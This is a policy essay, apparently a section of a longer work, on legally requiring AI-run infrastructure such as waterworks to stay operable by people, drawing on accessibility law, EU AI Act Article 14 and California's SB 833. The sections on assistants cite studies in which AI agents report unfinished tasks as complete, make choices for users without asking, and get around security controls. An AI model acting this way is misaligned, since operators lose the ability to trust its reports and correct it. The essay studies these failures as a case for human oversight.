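Some disability scholars complain instead about who benefits from their movement's work. Zong and Elavsky describe a "ramping automation effect", in which disabled people fight for infrastructure and automated systems then take it over. Delivery robots need smooth pavements and curb cuts, as wheelchair users do, and the two now compete for the same space. In 2019 a robot in Pittsburgh reportedly blocked a wheelchair user from reaching a curb cut while she was crossing the road. Other users can be in a similar position. Drivers had always needed clear road markings, but Zong and Elavsky credit the makers of self-driving cars with much of the pressure that led to American rules on reflective markings in 2022.

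They see the same pattern online, where developers who neglected blind users for decades are now quick to provide text versions of their pages for AI. They argue that plain text made for a language model often lacks the headings and other structure a screen reader needs. Their main objection, which would stand even if the text worked perfectly for both, is that accessibility is a civil right, yet in practice disabled people have to wait until a company wants the same thing.

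Zong and Elavsky are criticising AI companies, not advocates of human control. Still, an operability duty would take a kind of law that disabled people won through years of protest and use it to ease a worry of the general public. In *Disability as Metaphor in American Law*, Dorfman (2022) objects to a similar practice, "disability frame advocacy", in which lawyers and scholars use disability law to argue for people who have no impairment, such as the poor or the homeless. Under the ADA, the right to accommodation depends on a physical or mental impairment. Dorfman warns that if everyone is somehow disabled, the public may conclude that nobody deserves special protection. This warning applies especially to an operability duty, because it would benefit everyone who drinks tap water.

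Mark Weber, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2023, agrees with most of it but thinks that trying to stop people from using disability as a metaphor is "tilting at windmills". He adds that measures against other kinds of disadvantage should be judged on their own terms. This suggests the best reply, which is that advocates of an operability duty don't have to claim that AI "disables" anyone. They can base their moral case on public safety and use accessibility law only as evidence about how legislators turn usability into a duty, which is a question of drafting, enforcement and cost. Legislators could then pass a separate law and leave the ADA's definition of disability alone.

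The two causes also overlap. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) repeats a call by Mankoff and colleagues for AI systems to be "interpretable, overridable" and open to checks that disabled people can carry out. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, treat accessible, plain-language screens as a precondition for human oversight, because reviewers must be able to read and understand something to correct it. They built a system on this principle but report no user study. An operability duty could likewise require accessible emergency controls, which disabled operators could help design and test.

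This is a better answer to Dorfman than to Zong and Elavsky, whose complaint is about priorities. If a legislature soon paid for manual controls in every waterworks while most websites still failed blind users, that would be another example of what they are complaining about.

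## Whether an AI assistant can serve as the human interface

A law that protects control panels and web forms would be pointless if people no longer needed them. Perhaps people will soon run systems by telling an AI assistant what to do, and the assistant will carry out their instructions and generate any display they need. Owners would then have to maintain only the machine interface, because the assistant would translate it for people.

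### The case for the assistant

Salesforce sums up the idea as "the conversation is the interface". With Headless 360 it launched an "Experience Layer", which separates what an agent does from how the result looks. An agent that rebooks a flight can show the traveller a card to approve, and the same card works in Slack, ChatGPT or Microsoft Teams. This resembles the investor Tunguz's idea of "plastic" interfaces.

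*The Interface Is No Longer the Product*, an article on the Mozilla.ai blog, gives a reason to welcome the change: today's software makes people turn what they want into many small operations. A sales manager who wants to know how business is going, for example, has to log calls and fill in fields. Software built for agents would keep one structured record of the work and produce a slide deck, memo or dashboard from it on request.

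Part of the technology already exists. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a language model answers a request by writing a complete interactive web page. In tests on about 90 requests, human raters preferred the generated page to the usual formatted text 82.8% of the time. When the alternative was a page made by a hired web developer, they chose the developer's page half the time and the generated page 35% of the time, and otherwise had no preference.

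The requests were for things like an explanation of fractals, and the raters judged which page they preferred, not whether they could operate anything with it. The comparison also left out the time it took to generate each page, which could be a minute or two. An operator with 35 minutes to spare can wait that long. A page that moves the stop button every night is a bigger problem for her. An owner could presumably instruct the AI to keep the controls in the same place, but a display with fixed controls is an ordinary control panel, which doesn't need an AI to redraw it.

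### What disabled users gain

Disabled people may benefit most from AI assistants. AbilityNet points out that a single spoken or typed instruction could save someone with a mobility impairment from working through a long series of controls, and someone with a cognitive impairment from filling in a confusing form. A customer who can't use a bank's website could check her balance and make payments by asking an assistant.

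*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these gains. Four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for a week on everyday tasks such as shopping and scheduling. They completed 40% of tasks with the agent, compared with 25% with only a screen reader, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217.

But participants often couldn't tell what the agent had done. It reported 484 tasks as complete, but only 189 were. In 113 cases it clearly failed, for example by buying the "cheapest" item without sorting by price. In the other 182, the request left a choice open and the agent made it without asking. One participant wanted the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. In 95% of the cases where the agent chose for them, participants never realised they had a choice.

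Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such points and describes the options. Ten other blind or low-vision people completed more than twice as many tasks with it as with the earlier type of agent, though they took longer. All these agents used models that are now well out of date, and current ones would surely make fewer outright mistakes. But even a perfect model would need the user's answer or a record of their preferences to reliably pick the flavour they want. The participants in the first study also wanted instructions for doing tasks by hand when the automation fell short.

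AbilityNet adds that assistants may misunderstand people whose disability affects their speech, and that a conversation may not guide a person step by step the way a well-designed form does. So replacing the form with an assistant would create a new barrier for some disabled users.

### When the assistant fails too

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that outages are common but that all three failing together is unusual. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone. A company that used one of the three to run its operations and another as its backup could have lost both.

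An assistant can also share a network with the system it controls, so one fault can disrupt both. Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of many websites, had a fault on 18 November 2025 that disrupted transit systems and ChatGPT, according to OPB's *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025). A transit worker relying on ChatGPT for help in that emergency might have found it unavailable. The dashboard where Cloudflare's customers manage their service was mostly working, but most of them couldn't log in because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed (Cloudflare, 2025).

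An AI assistant can be a much worse backup for the AI that runs a waterworks if both depend on the same supplier, even if the assistant itself is just as reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI running the waterworks and the assistant operators would use instead are each out of action 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each one's downtime comes from a shared supplier, both are out at least 0.5% of the time, or almost 44 hours a year.

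Sharing a model causes a different problem, which can occur while every system is online. If the same model runs the pumps and answers the operator's questions, it may misread a faulty gauge the same way in both roles and report that everything is normal.

### Checking what the assistant reports

If an operator asks an assistant whether it closed a valve, the answer comes from the same program that may have failed to close it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 failures that users of AI agents had described on Reddit. In 10.3% of them, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user later discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting that file as updated. The percentage is a share of complaints, many of them from programmers, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport what they do.

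Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure. The failures users considered most serious tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice, including agents misreporting their actions or getting around security controls. The researchers recommend showing users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short video replay, so that they don't have to rely on the agent's report. They also warn that raw logs are tedious to read and don't show how each action relates to the task, so an operator would learn little from a list of ten thousand valve commands.

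Morae let users ask for one company's model to check a task done by another company's model. This can catch a task wrongly reported as finished. But if both models get their information from the same broken gauge, both will report the wrong water level.

Operators need to be able to correct an assistant's mistakes as well as notice them. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that users were unsure how to control agents and recover from their errors, and wanted better ways to steer agents while the agents were working. If an assistant only accepts new requests, the operator has to describe the problem and rely on the assistant to interpret it correctly.

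### Text written for language models

If the assistant fails, people might still be able to read what the owner publishes for machines. Some websites offer a plain-text version of their pages for language models, using a convention called llms.txt. One example is the site for Svelte, a web development toolkit.

A plain-text file may not serve blind readers well, even though screen readers work with text. Zong and Elavsky explain that people who use screen readers depend on the structure of a page. A sighted customer looking for her water company's emergency number can glance down the page to find the right heading. A blind customer hears the page one piece at a time, so she uses keyboard commands to jump between headings or skip the menu and go straight to the main text. These commands work only if the page's code labels its headings and regions. A plain-text file may mark each heading with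 a symbol, but the screen reader treats it as an ordinary character, so she may have to listen from the top.

A language model can take in the whole file at once, so its makers have little need for those labels. Zong and Elavsky expect them to have little need for the image descriptions that blind people rely on either, because models can increasingly interpret the images themselves. They worry that developers will start to treat "machine-readable" as meaning "accessible". An assistant could probably rebuild the missing headings, but only while the assistant itself was working.

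### Accessibility overlays

Website owners have already tried using automation, in the form of accessibility overlays, in place of an accessible interface. An overlay is an add-on that changes how a page looks or behaves in the visitor's browser without permanently changing the website's code. Perkins Access describes two types. One is a toolbar that lets visitors adjust settings like text size and contrast. The other looks for errors, such as a button without a label, as the page loads and tries to repair them automatically.

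The company accessiBe sold a product called accessWidget, usually for $490 a year. It advertised that one line of code would immediately meet 30% of WCAG's requirements, and that AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours and then rescan the site daily. Its home page also offered a compliance statement and certifications, so customers could get the repair and the proof that it had worked from the same seller.

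The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that these claims were false or unsupported. Its complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd*, lists problems that people found by testing websites manually. A photograph of meat was described as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". Some keyboard users couldn't get out of a search box, and a screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button. According to the complaint, accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked. The FTC also alleged that the company had passed off paid articles as independent reviews, including one that cost it $1,900.

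AccessiBe settled the case. The FTC announced a proposed order in January 2025, and the commissioners approved it 3–0 in April. The FTC required the company to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website meet WCAG or keep it compliant. The order lasts 20 years and requires annual compliance reports, according to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*. The order does not ban overlays. Because the case concerned advertising, it mainly protected the businesses that bought the product, and any refunds would go to them rather than to the disabled people who couldn't use their websites.

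Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara surveyed and interviewed blind and low-vision web users. CREATE's *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024) reports that 42% of the survey respondents had stopped using websites with overlays, most often because the site had become less accessible. Of the 34 people who rated an overlay's effectiveness, 24 chose "not very effective" or "not at all effective". Some overlays had a screen-reader mode that clashed with the visitor's own screen reader. A few participants liked being able to adjust text size or contrast. The sample is small, but the complaints are consistent with the FTC's case.

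A current AI model would probably describe the meat correctly, so the technical failures of overlays may not carry over to assistants. But an owner still has the same incentive to buy an assistant that looks like an interface for everyone and then stop maintaining the controls underneath. *From Struggle to Success* (2026), which reviews the research on overlays, notes that they can hide lasting barriers and give companies a false sense of compliance. The paper instead presents AskEase, an assistant that guides screen-reader users step by step through a program's existing interface without changing it.

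### When an assistant would be enough

A human-operable system can't rely on the AI that normally runs it, but the definition allows some others. The operator of a waterworks could use a separate assistant, as long as she could still observe, understand and direct the system herself. The conditions in the table would make that possible.

| Condition | At the waterworks | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
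| Independence | The assistant runs on its own computer at the plant and uses a different model from the AI that runs the pumps | Cut the internet connection and shut down the other AI and its servers |
| A view of the raw state | A fixed screen shows the gauge readings and valve positions without any AI in between | Have the assistant report a wrong water level and see whether the operator notices |
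| A separate record | A log that the assistant can't edit groups its commands by pump and tank | Ask the assistant what it did last night and compare its answer with the log |
| A path without AI | The operator can run the pumps from a simple panel or by hand | Switch off every AI and time the crew |

Independence is the hardest of these to prove. Models from different companies may make similar mistakes because their makers trained them on similar material, and the outage of September 2026 shows that separate suppliers can fail on the same day. The path without AI therefore matters most. But once the owner has provided it and trained people to use it, they can operate the waterworks without the assistant, which becomes a convenience.

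The objection is stronger for services where people can wait. A customer who wants to dispute a water bill may need only an assistant and a phone number to call when the assistant is down or can't understand her. The staff who keep the water running also need the control panel.

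## How an accessibility duty is written, and how an operability duty would be

If a law told a water utility only to keep "adequate human controls", the owner, the inspector and eventually a judge would have to decide what that meant. Legislators faced the same problem with the word "accessible" in accessibility laws, and solved it by specifying who must comply, how the requirements differ for old and new buildings, what an inspector should measure and which excuses are acceptable. The argument's third premise is that they could do the same for human controls.

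### Who has to comply

The ADA identifies private businesses by type, which lets most owners work out quickly whether the law applies to them. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations and in Commercial Facilities* (1991), list twelve categories of "public accommodation", including hotels, restaurants, zoos and funeral parlours. The law exempts religious organisations, most private clubs, and inns with five or fewer rooms where the owner lives. "Commercial facilities" such as factories have to follow the rules for new construction and alterations but don't have to remove barriers from buildings they aren't altering.

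An operability law couldn't copy the exemptions, though. The federal Access Board's *Americans with Disabilities Act Accessibility Standards* exempt spaces that only service staff visit for maintenance, repair or occasional monitoring, such as water and sewage pump rooms and electric substations. They also exempt controls meant only for service or maintenance staff. This makes sense in a law about access to buildings, but a pump room is one of the first places an operability law should cover. The exemptions also mean that a disabled operator can't rely on the building standards for access to the pump, although the ADA separately entitles employees to reasonable accommodation.

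### New buildings, old buildings and alterations

The ADA's requirements for a business depend on whether it is constructing a new building, altering an existing one or leaving one as it is. The last column lists possible equivalents for a waterworks.

| Situation | Duty under the ADA | Possible duty for a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| New building | Full access, unless the terrain makes it structurally impracticable | Human controls throughout the plant |
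| Alteration | Access to the altered part "to the maximum extent feasible" | Human controls for whatever the new control system runs |
| Existing building | Removal of barriers where this is "readily achievable" | Cheap repairs, such as labelling valves and freeing a stuck handwheel |

"Readily achievable" means easy to do and not very expensive. The rules give 21 examples, from installing a ramp to moving a paper towel dispenser. The *Title III Technical Assistance Manual*, official guidance that Corada reproduces, explains that the duty is weaker for existing buildings because retrofitting may be expensive, while designers can include access in a new building without adding much to the cost.

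A business that alters an area central to its work, such as a bank's customer lobby, must also make the route to that area accessible, along with the toilets, telephones and drinking fountains that serve it. It doesn't have to spend more than 20% of the cost of the alteration on that access. If a bank spends $100,000 on its lobby and a fully accessible route would cost $35,000, the bank has to spend up to $20,000, starting with the entrance, then the route, then a toilet. It can't avoid this duty by dividing the work into small jobs. If it leaves the route inaccessible and makes further alterations within three years, the 20% limit applies to the combined cost of the alterations.

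A similar rule could require a utility that spends $1 million on an AI control system to spend up to $200,000 on controls for people. Both sides could calculate the limit in advance. But $200,000 might buy only half of a manual system, and that half might be useless on its own. The ADA partly avoids this problem by ranking improvements by priority, since an accessible entrance is useful even if the toilets aren't accessible yet. At a waterworks, the money might go first to manual controls for disinfection and for the valves that keep contaminated water out of the network.

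Legislators would also have to change the definition of an alteration. Under the ADA, replacing "controls" doesn't trigger the duty to improve the route to the altered area, and changes to electrical systems count as alterations only if they affect how usable the building is. At a waterworks, a software update could make the operator's panel useless without any physical change to the building.

Another useful rule in the building standards prohibits alterations that reduce access below the level required for new construction. The Access Board's *Revised 508 Standards and 255 Guidelines* contain a similar rule for telecommunications equipment, but they let a manufacturer discontinue a product. An operability law with that exception would have a large gap, because it would allow closures like that of HMRC's filing service.

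### Measurements and outcomes

A technical criterion tells builders what to measure. One WCAG criterion concerns the contrast between text and its background, which matters to people with poor eyesight. Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, according to this formula:

*contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)*

L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Designers usually specify a shade of grey with a number from 0 to 255. Grey 118 has a luminance of about 0.1812, so on a white page its ratio is 1.05 / 0.2312, or 4.54, and the text passes. Grey 119 is slightly lighter, with a luminance of about 0.1845. Its ratio is 4.48, so it fails. Hardly anyone could see the difference, but two inspectors using the formula will always agree. The formula measures only contrast, so a page that nobody can understand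 may still pass.

Physical controls have measurable criteria too. Under Section 508, a person must be able to work at least one version of a control with one hand, without grasping tightly or twisting the wrist, and with no more than 5 pounds of force. An inspector could check the force with a spring scale.

A *functional performance criterion* describes what a person must be able to do and leaves the design open. For example, if a device has a visual mode of operation, Section 508 requires at least one mode that works without vision. The device could speak, or it could have buttons that people can identify by touch. The Access Board's *Preamble to the Final Rule* explains that Section 508 requires the Board to publish both technical and functional performance criteria. The European accessibility standard EN 301 549 also combines the two.

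The functional criteria apply where the technical criteria don't cover a function of the product. They also help to settle claims of *equivalent facilitation*, which permits a different design if it makes the product at least roughly as accessible and usable as the prescribed one would. If an operability law required a switch beside every pump, equivalent facilitation might let a utility install one hard-wired panel in the control room instead. The utility might also claim that an AI assistant was equivalent, so the law would need a functional criterion strict enough to rule out an assistant that fails along with the AI running the pumps.

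A more basic problem with copying Section 508's criteria is that most of them begin with a condition, such as "Where a visual mode of operation is provided". Headless software has no visual mode, so that criterion doesn't apply to it. The rules for physical controls likewise apply only "where provided". Section 508 also has a general duty to make all functions accessible, but it explains this duty as giving disabled people access to information comparable to everyone else's. An agency that removed every screen could argue that it had treated everyone equally. That standard suits a law about equal access, but an operability law would have to require that a human interface exist.

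The White House came closer to this in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which recommends that people be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate" and reach a human when a system fails. In urgent cases, human help should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. For example, a building manager could open a door when the card reader breaks. The blueprint was never binding, and it is mainly about people whose benefits, jobs or medical care depend on an automated decision. A utility could follow it by having staff answer the telephone, even if none of them could run the pumps. But it also recommends training the people who provide the fallback and maintaining the fallback for as long as the automated system is in use, and legislators could apply both recommendations to a control panel.

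### Acceptable excuses

The ADA defines an undue burden as "significant difficulty or expense". Whether a cost is too great depends on what the measure involves and on the resources of the site and any parent company. The same factors determine whether removing a barrier is "readily achievable", but the duty to remove barriers is weaker, so a cost can be high enough to excuse a site from it without being an undue burden.

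A federal agency that claims undue burden under Section 508 must explain why in writing, comply as far as it can without that burden, and give disabled people the information in another way. An agency that can't find a compliant product on the market must buy the one that best meets the standards and document its search. Small water utilities would probably need a similar rule, because they have to choose from whatever control systems suppliers sell.

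*Fundamental alteration* is a more dangerous excuse to copy. It applies when compliance would change the nature of the product or service. A utility whose network only an AI could balance might argue that making the network operable by people would fundamentally alter it. Its argument would be stronger the more thoroughly it had designed the network to run without people.

The exception for new buildings is a better model. It excuses full compliance only in the rare cases where the "unique characteristics of terrain" prevent it, and the builder must still comply as far as the terrain allows. An operability law could likewise excuse difficulties that come from the site or the physics of the process, but not those that come from the owner's choice of software or system design.

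### Fixed standards and changing ones

Technical criteria go out of date. The Access Board is supposed to review the Section 508 standards periodically, but the standards still rely on WCAG 2.0, which dates from 2008. The Justice Department's 2024 web rule for state and local governments uses WCAG 2.1 as published in June 2018.

In April 2026 the Department of Justice complained about the result in *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), which also gave governments another year to comply. The 2018 text is fixed, but it links to explanatory pages that the World Wide Web Consortium can edit at any time. In 2025 the consortium had updated two pages about criterion 1.1.1, which covers images and other non-text content. Some links led to material about WCAG 2.2, a later version that the department had not adopted. The department argued that governments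 could face lawsuits over requirements that had changed without notice. It also worried about a banner on the 2018 version that reads "This version is outdated!"

The complaint reflects a real dilemma. If legislators adopt a fixed version of a standard, the law becomes outdated when that version does, but if they adopt whatever version is current, a private organisation can change people's legal duties without the public consultation that a government rule normally requires.

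But the links are a much smaller problem than the department suggests. It claims that the explanatory pages "alter the requirements", although its own rule adopted only the 2018 text. The department's building rules already state that advisory notes and figures explain the requirements but aren't enforceable. A similar sentence in the web rule would have settled the legal status of the explanatory pages. Some uncertainty would remain, because a web designer unsure whether her description of a chart is good enough would still consult them.

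The building rules also show how to replace an old standard. When the department moved from its 1991 standards to a new edition in 2010, builders could use either for 18 months. Parts of existing buildings that met the 1991 standards could mostly stay as they were until the owner altered them. This "safe harbour" is fair for doorways but would be too generous for control panels, because changes to the AI can make an unaltered panel useless.

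An operability law could avoid much of the dilemma by setting the required outcome in the statute and leaving the technical details to a standard, which a regulator would revise in dated editions after consultation. The required outcome could be the basic service described earlier, and a panel would still have to deliver it even if the panel complied with an old edition.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

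Article 14 of the AI Act already requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively during use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article's full text. Article 14 lacks Section 508's condition "where provided", so a provider can't comply by leaving out the interface.

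The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They need the power to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider builds some of these measures into the system and may leave others to the organisation that uses it. An operability duty would need a similar division, because a supplier can install a panel but only the utility can keep trained staff.

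An overseer may decide not to use the AI, but Article 14 does not guarantee that a waterworks has another way to run its pumps. The article also applies only to high-risk AI. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, so an AI that only schedules pumps to save electricity might not count. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk.

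The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready first.

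Article 16 of the Act also requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems meet the accessibility requirements of the European Accessibility Act and of an earlier directive on public-sector websites and apps. In principle, this helps disabled overseers as well as disabled customers, but the two directives deal mostly with public websites and consumer products and services, so Article 16 may add little for someone who works at a control-room screen.

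Regulators will also need a way to test whether oversight is effective. Langer and colleagues compare two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has received training and a warning about automation bias. This is cheap, but an overseer could satisfy every item and still miss the AI's mistakes. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override the ones they should. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs specialists, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody knows how often to repeat it as software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist result is unclear. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement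 could pass as compliant.

A waterworks crew should be easier to test than people overseeing an AI's hiring decisions, because a pressure gauge shows whether the crew kept the water flowing, while experts can disagree about whether a job applicant was treated fairly. A drill can therefore serve as the empirical test, though it will show only that the crew can handle the kind of failure it simulates.

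### California's SB 833

California's legislators tried to regulate AI in infrastructure more directly. The first version of Senate Bill 833, by Senator McNerney, only declared an intention to ban AI from making or executing plans for critical infrastructure. Later versions allowed AI but required human approval. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) records that the Senate passed the bill 37–0 and quotes McNerney as saying that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans".

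CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) contains each version of the bill. The last version covers state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. It lists water systems as a critical sector but would not have covered a private or city-owned waterworks, which is not a state agency. A person in each covered agency would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve every plan or action before the AI carried it out. If the agency's oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation, the agency could have reviewed the AI's actions periodically instead.

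Some exception was necessary. An AI that proposes one pumping schedule a day can easily wait for approval, but nobody could properly review all 8,640 daily actions of one that adjusts a valve every ten seconds. Yet the wording would reward agencies for choosing the faster system, because approval becomes more disruptive the more often an AI acts. The agency's own staff would decide whether the exception applied, based on the disruption to the AI system rather than the risk to the public. An earlier, narrower version exempted only existing systems, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that would "destabilize" them.

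A better exception would have people approve limits, as they do for a protection relay. Staff could set a range for each valve, and the AI would need permission only to go outside it. Even then, the bill would not have made the systems human-operable, because it didn't require anyone to be able to work without the AI.

The bill also lost a requirement to report serious AI incidents, including failures that needed "manual intervention to prevent harm or restore service". These reports could have shown how often people need manual controls. The senator agreed to remove the requirement because of concerns that included conflicts with other bills. The committee's analysis suggests that this also removed the main objection of the industry opponents, led by the trade group TechNet. An Assembly committee nevertheless held the bill on 13 August 2026, which kept it from going further. By then, the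 bill's 1 July 2026 deadline for agencies to comply had passed.

### A draft clause for a water utility

The third premise looks sound for a waterworks, because legislators could assemble most of the duty from wording that already exists and test the result with a drill. It is weaker for services without such a clear physical outcome. A clause might read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

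> 1. A water utility that serves more than 3,000 people must be able to provide basic service for 72 hours without any AI.
> 2. "Basic service" means safe drinking water at a pressure of at least 20 pounds per square inch at every connection.
> 3. Available, trained staff must be able to take over before an AI failure interrupts basic service or endangers anyone. Their controls and readings must work when the AI, its servers and its outside network connections are off.
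> 4. The utility must demonstrate this in a drill every year, and within 60 days of any change that could affect how staff run the system. It may use any equipment that passes.
> 5. The regulator may allow up to three years to adapt existing equipment if an earlier date would be an undue burden. The utility must publish its reasons and arrange a substitute in the meantime. It may not rely on a difficulty created by its own design choices.

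The first argument would be about the phrase "any AI", because it determines which programs a utility must switch off for the drill. California's bill defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which might include a simple program that predicts demand from last week's readings. Utilities would want a narrower definition so that they could keep such tools running. But the draft's broad wording avoids another dispute. If the law applied only where AI "controls" the pumps, utilities could argue that it didn't cover them because their AI only recommends actions and an operator clicks "accept".

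Defining "basic service" would involve people who don't work for the utility. The fire department would want enough pressure for hydrants, and a hospital might need more water than the minimum provides. Residents at the top of a hill would insist on "every connection", while the utility would probably offer "95% of connections", because the last few could be the most expensive to supply by hand.

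The staffing dispute is partly arithmetic. Running the plant by hand for 72 hours takes six trained people if two must work at a time and each works one eight-hour shift a day. A small utility with four operators would ask to share a crew with its neighbours. That would work for a local fault, but if five towns bought their AI from the same supplier, all five could need the crew on the same night. The effect of the duty would therefore depend on whether "available" meant available to one town or to all of them at once.

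In the fourth paragraph, "any change that could affect how staff run the system" follows the ADA's definition of an alteration. A supplier may update its AI every month, far more often than a builder remodels a lobby, and a full drill each time would exhaust the crew. Utilities would ask for an exemption for minor updates. Legislators would then need a version of the ADA's three-year rule to stop suppliers from dividing one major change into a series of minor ones.

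"Undue burden" would raise the question of whose money counts. A small waterworks might be unable to afford a new panel that its parent company could easily buy. The ADA's definition includes the parent company's resources, and an operability law could do the same.

The last sentence of the clause would probably cause the longest dispute. Utilities would say they had inherited their networks, or that only one supplier had made an offer and its system couldn't run without AI. Some would point out that regulators had pressed for less leakage and lower energy use, and that utilities had used intricate designs to achieve both. Legislators could reduce these disputes by applying the sentence only to designs that a utility approves after the law takes effect, but utilities would then have a reason to sign their contracts before that date.

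## Who enforces accessibility law

The argument's fourth premise is that somebody can enforce an operability duty. A utility that ignored the draft clause would be breaking the law, but it would face no consequences unless somebody noticed and had the power to act. Accessibility laws offer several models of enforcement, which differ in who acts and what they can win.

| Route | Who acts | What they can obtain |
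|---|---|---|
| Private suit under the ADA | A disabled person who meets a barrier | A court order to remove the barrier, and legal fees |
| Government suit under the ADA | The US Attorney General | A court order, damages and civil penalties |
| Complaint | Anyone affected | An investigation, if the regulator decides to open one |
| Procurement | A public body that is buying a product | A contract that requires accessibility |
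| Market surveillance under the European Accessibility Act | A national regulator | A deadline for repairs, then restrictions on the product or service, then a fine |

### Private suits

The United States relies mainly on a private right of action, which lets an affected person sue without waiting for a regulator. Title III of the ADA, which covers businesses open to the public, doesn't require that person to complain to an agency first. Congress clearly expected such suits, according to The Regulatory Review's *Debunking Disability Enforcement Myths* (2021), as it had under the civil rights laws of the 1960s.

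If the plaintiff wins, the court can order the business to build a ramp or repair its website, and to pay her lawyer, but it can't award her damages. Bagenstos (2006), in *The Perversity of Limited Civil Rights Remedies*, describes this as a compromise in which the ADA's supporters agreed to accept a law without damages. Some states allow damages under their own laws. In California, for example, a plaintiff can add a claim for damages under the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act.

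The law firm Seyfarth, which defends businesses, counts the federal suits every year. Plaintiffs filed 2,722 under Title III in 2013, a record 11,452 in 2021 and 8,667 in 2025 (Ryan, *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Filings Fall Slightly to 8,667 in 2025*). They filed another 5,006 in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half since 2021 (Vu, Launey and Ryan, 2026).

A growing share of federal accessibility suits concern websites. Launey and Vu (2026) found 3,117 such suits in 2025, or 36% of the total, up from 814 in 2017 but below the peak of 3,255 in 2022. They searched court records by keyword, so they may have missed some. Level Access, a company that sells accessibility services, puts the 2025 figure above 5,000, including suits in state courts.

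Where people sue depends heavily on the local judges. California had almost half of federal Title III suits in the first half of 2026, but only four of the 3,117 federal website suits in 2025, while New York had 1,021. Launey and Vu explain that appeals courts in California have ruled that the ADA doesn't cover businesses that exist only online, while most of the New York trial judges who have considered the question think it does. An online-only shop could therefore lose a case in Manhattan that it would win in Los Angeles. In *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, Nakata (2026) reaches the same conclusion from that month's decisions.

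The Department of Justice could remove some of this uncertainty, but it has never set a technical standard for private websites. Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* says that companies want to know which standard would satisfy the department, and that only the department can tell them.

### Why a few people file so many suits

A small number of plaintiffs and lawyers bring many accessibility lawsuits, sometimes hundreds each. Businesses often call this abuse. Bagenstos argues that it is a predictable result of a law that provides for attorney's fees but not damages for plaintiffs.

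Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour, spends 20 hours on each case and wins three cases out of four. Four ordinary clients would pay her $24,000 for all 80 hours. Under the ADA, she can recover fees only for the 60 hours she spent on the cases she won, or $18,000 at the same rate. She can't make up the difference by taking a share of the damages, because there are none. Most lawyers will therefore prefer other work.

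The Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Buckhannon* made these cases riskier for plaintiffs' lawyers. They can collect fees from the defendant only when a court has formally changed the legal relationship between the two sides, for example by issuing a judgment. If a restaurant builds a ramp a month after someone sues it, the judge may dismiss the case because there is nothing left to order, and the lawyer earns nothing. A warning letter would let the restaurant start building sooner, so a lawyer who wants to be paid has good reason to sue without warning.

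The lawyers who still take such cases tend to be specialists. The building standards are long and technical, so learning them for one case isn't worth the effort, but a lawyer who knows them can bring cases against many more restaurants with little extra work. Other lawyers act out of conviction, and they are also unlikely to stop after one case.

Critics see the same incentives and blame the lawyers. Law & Liberty objects that a Title III plaintiff can sue a business without warning it or having been its customer. Perry and Liegel (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, complain of "drive-by" lawsuits and false allegations, and argue that fees rather than access motivate much of the litigation. Members of Congress repeatedly proposed an ADA Notification Act, which would have made plaintiffs give written notice and wait 90 days before suing. The actor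 Clint Eastwood testified in favour of it.

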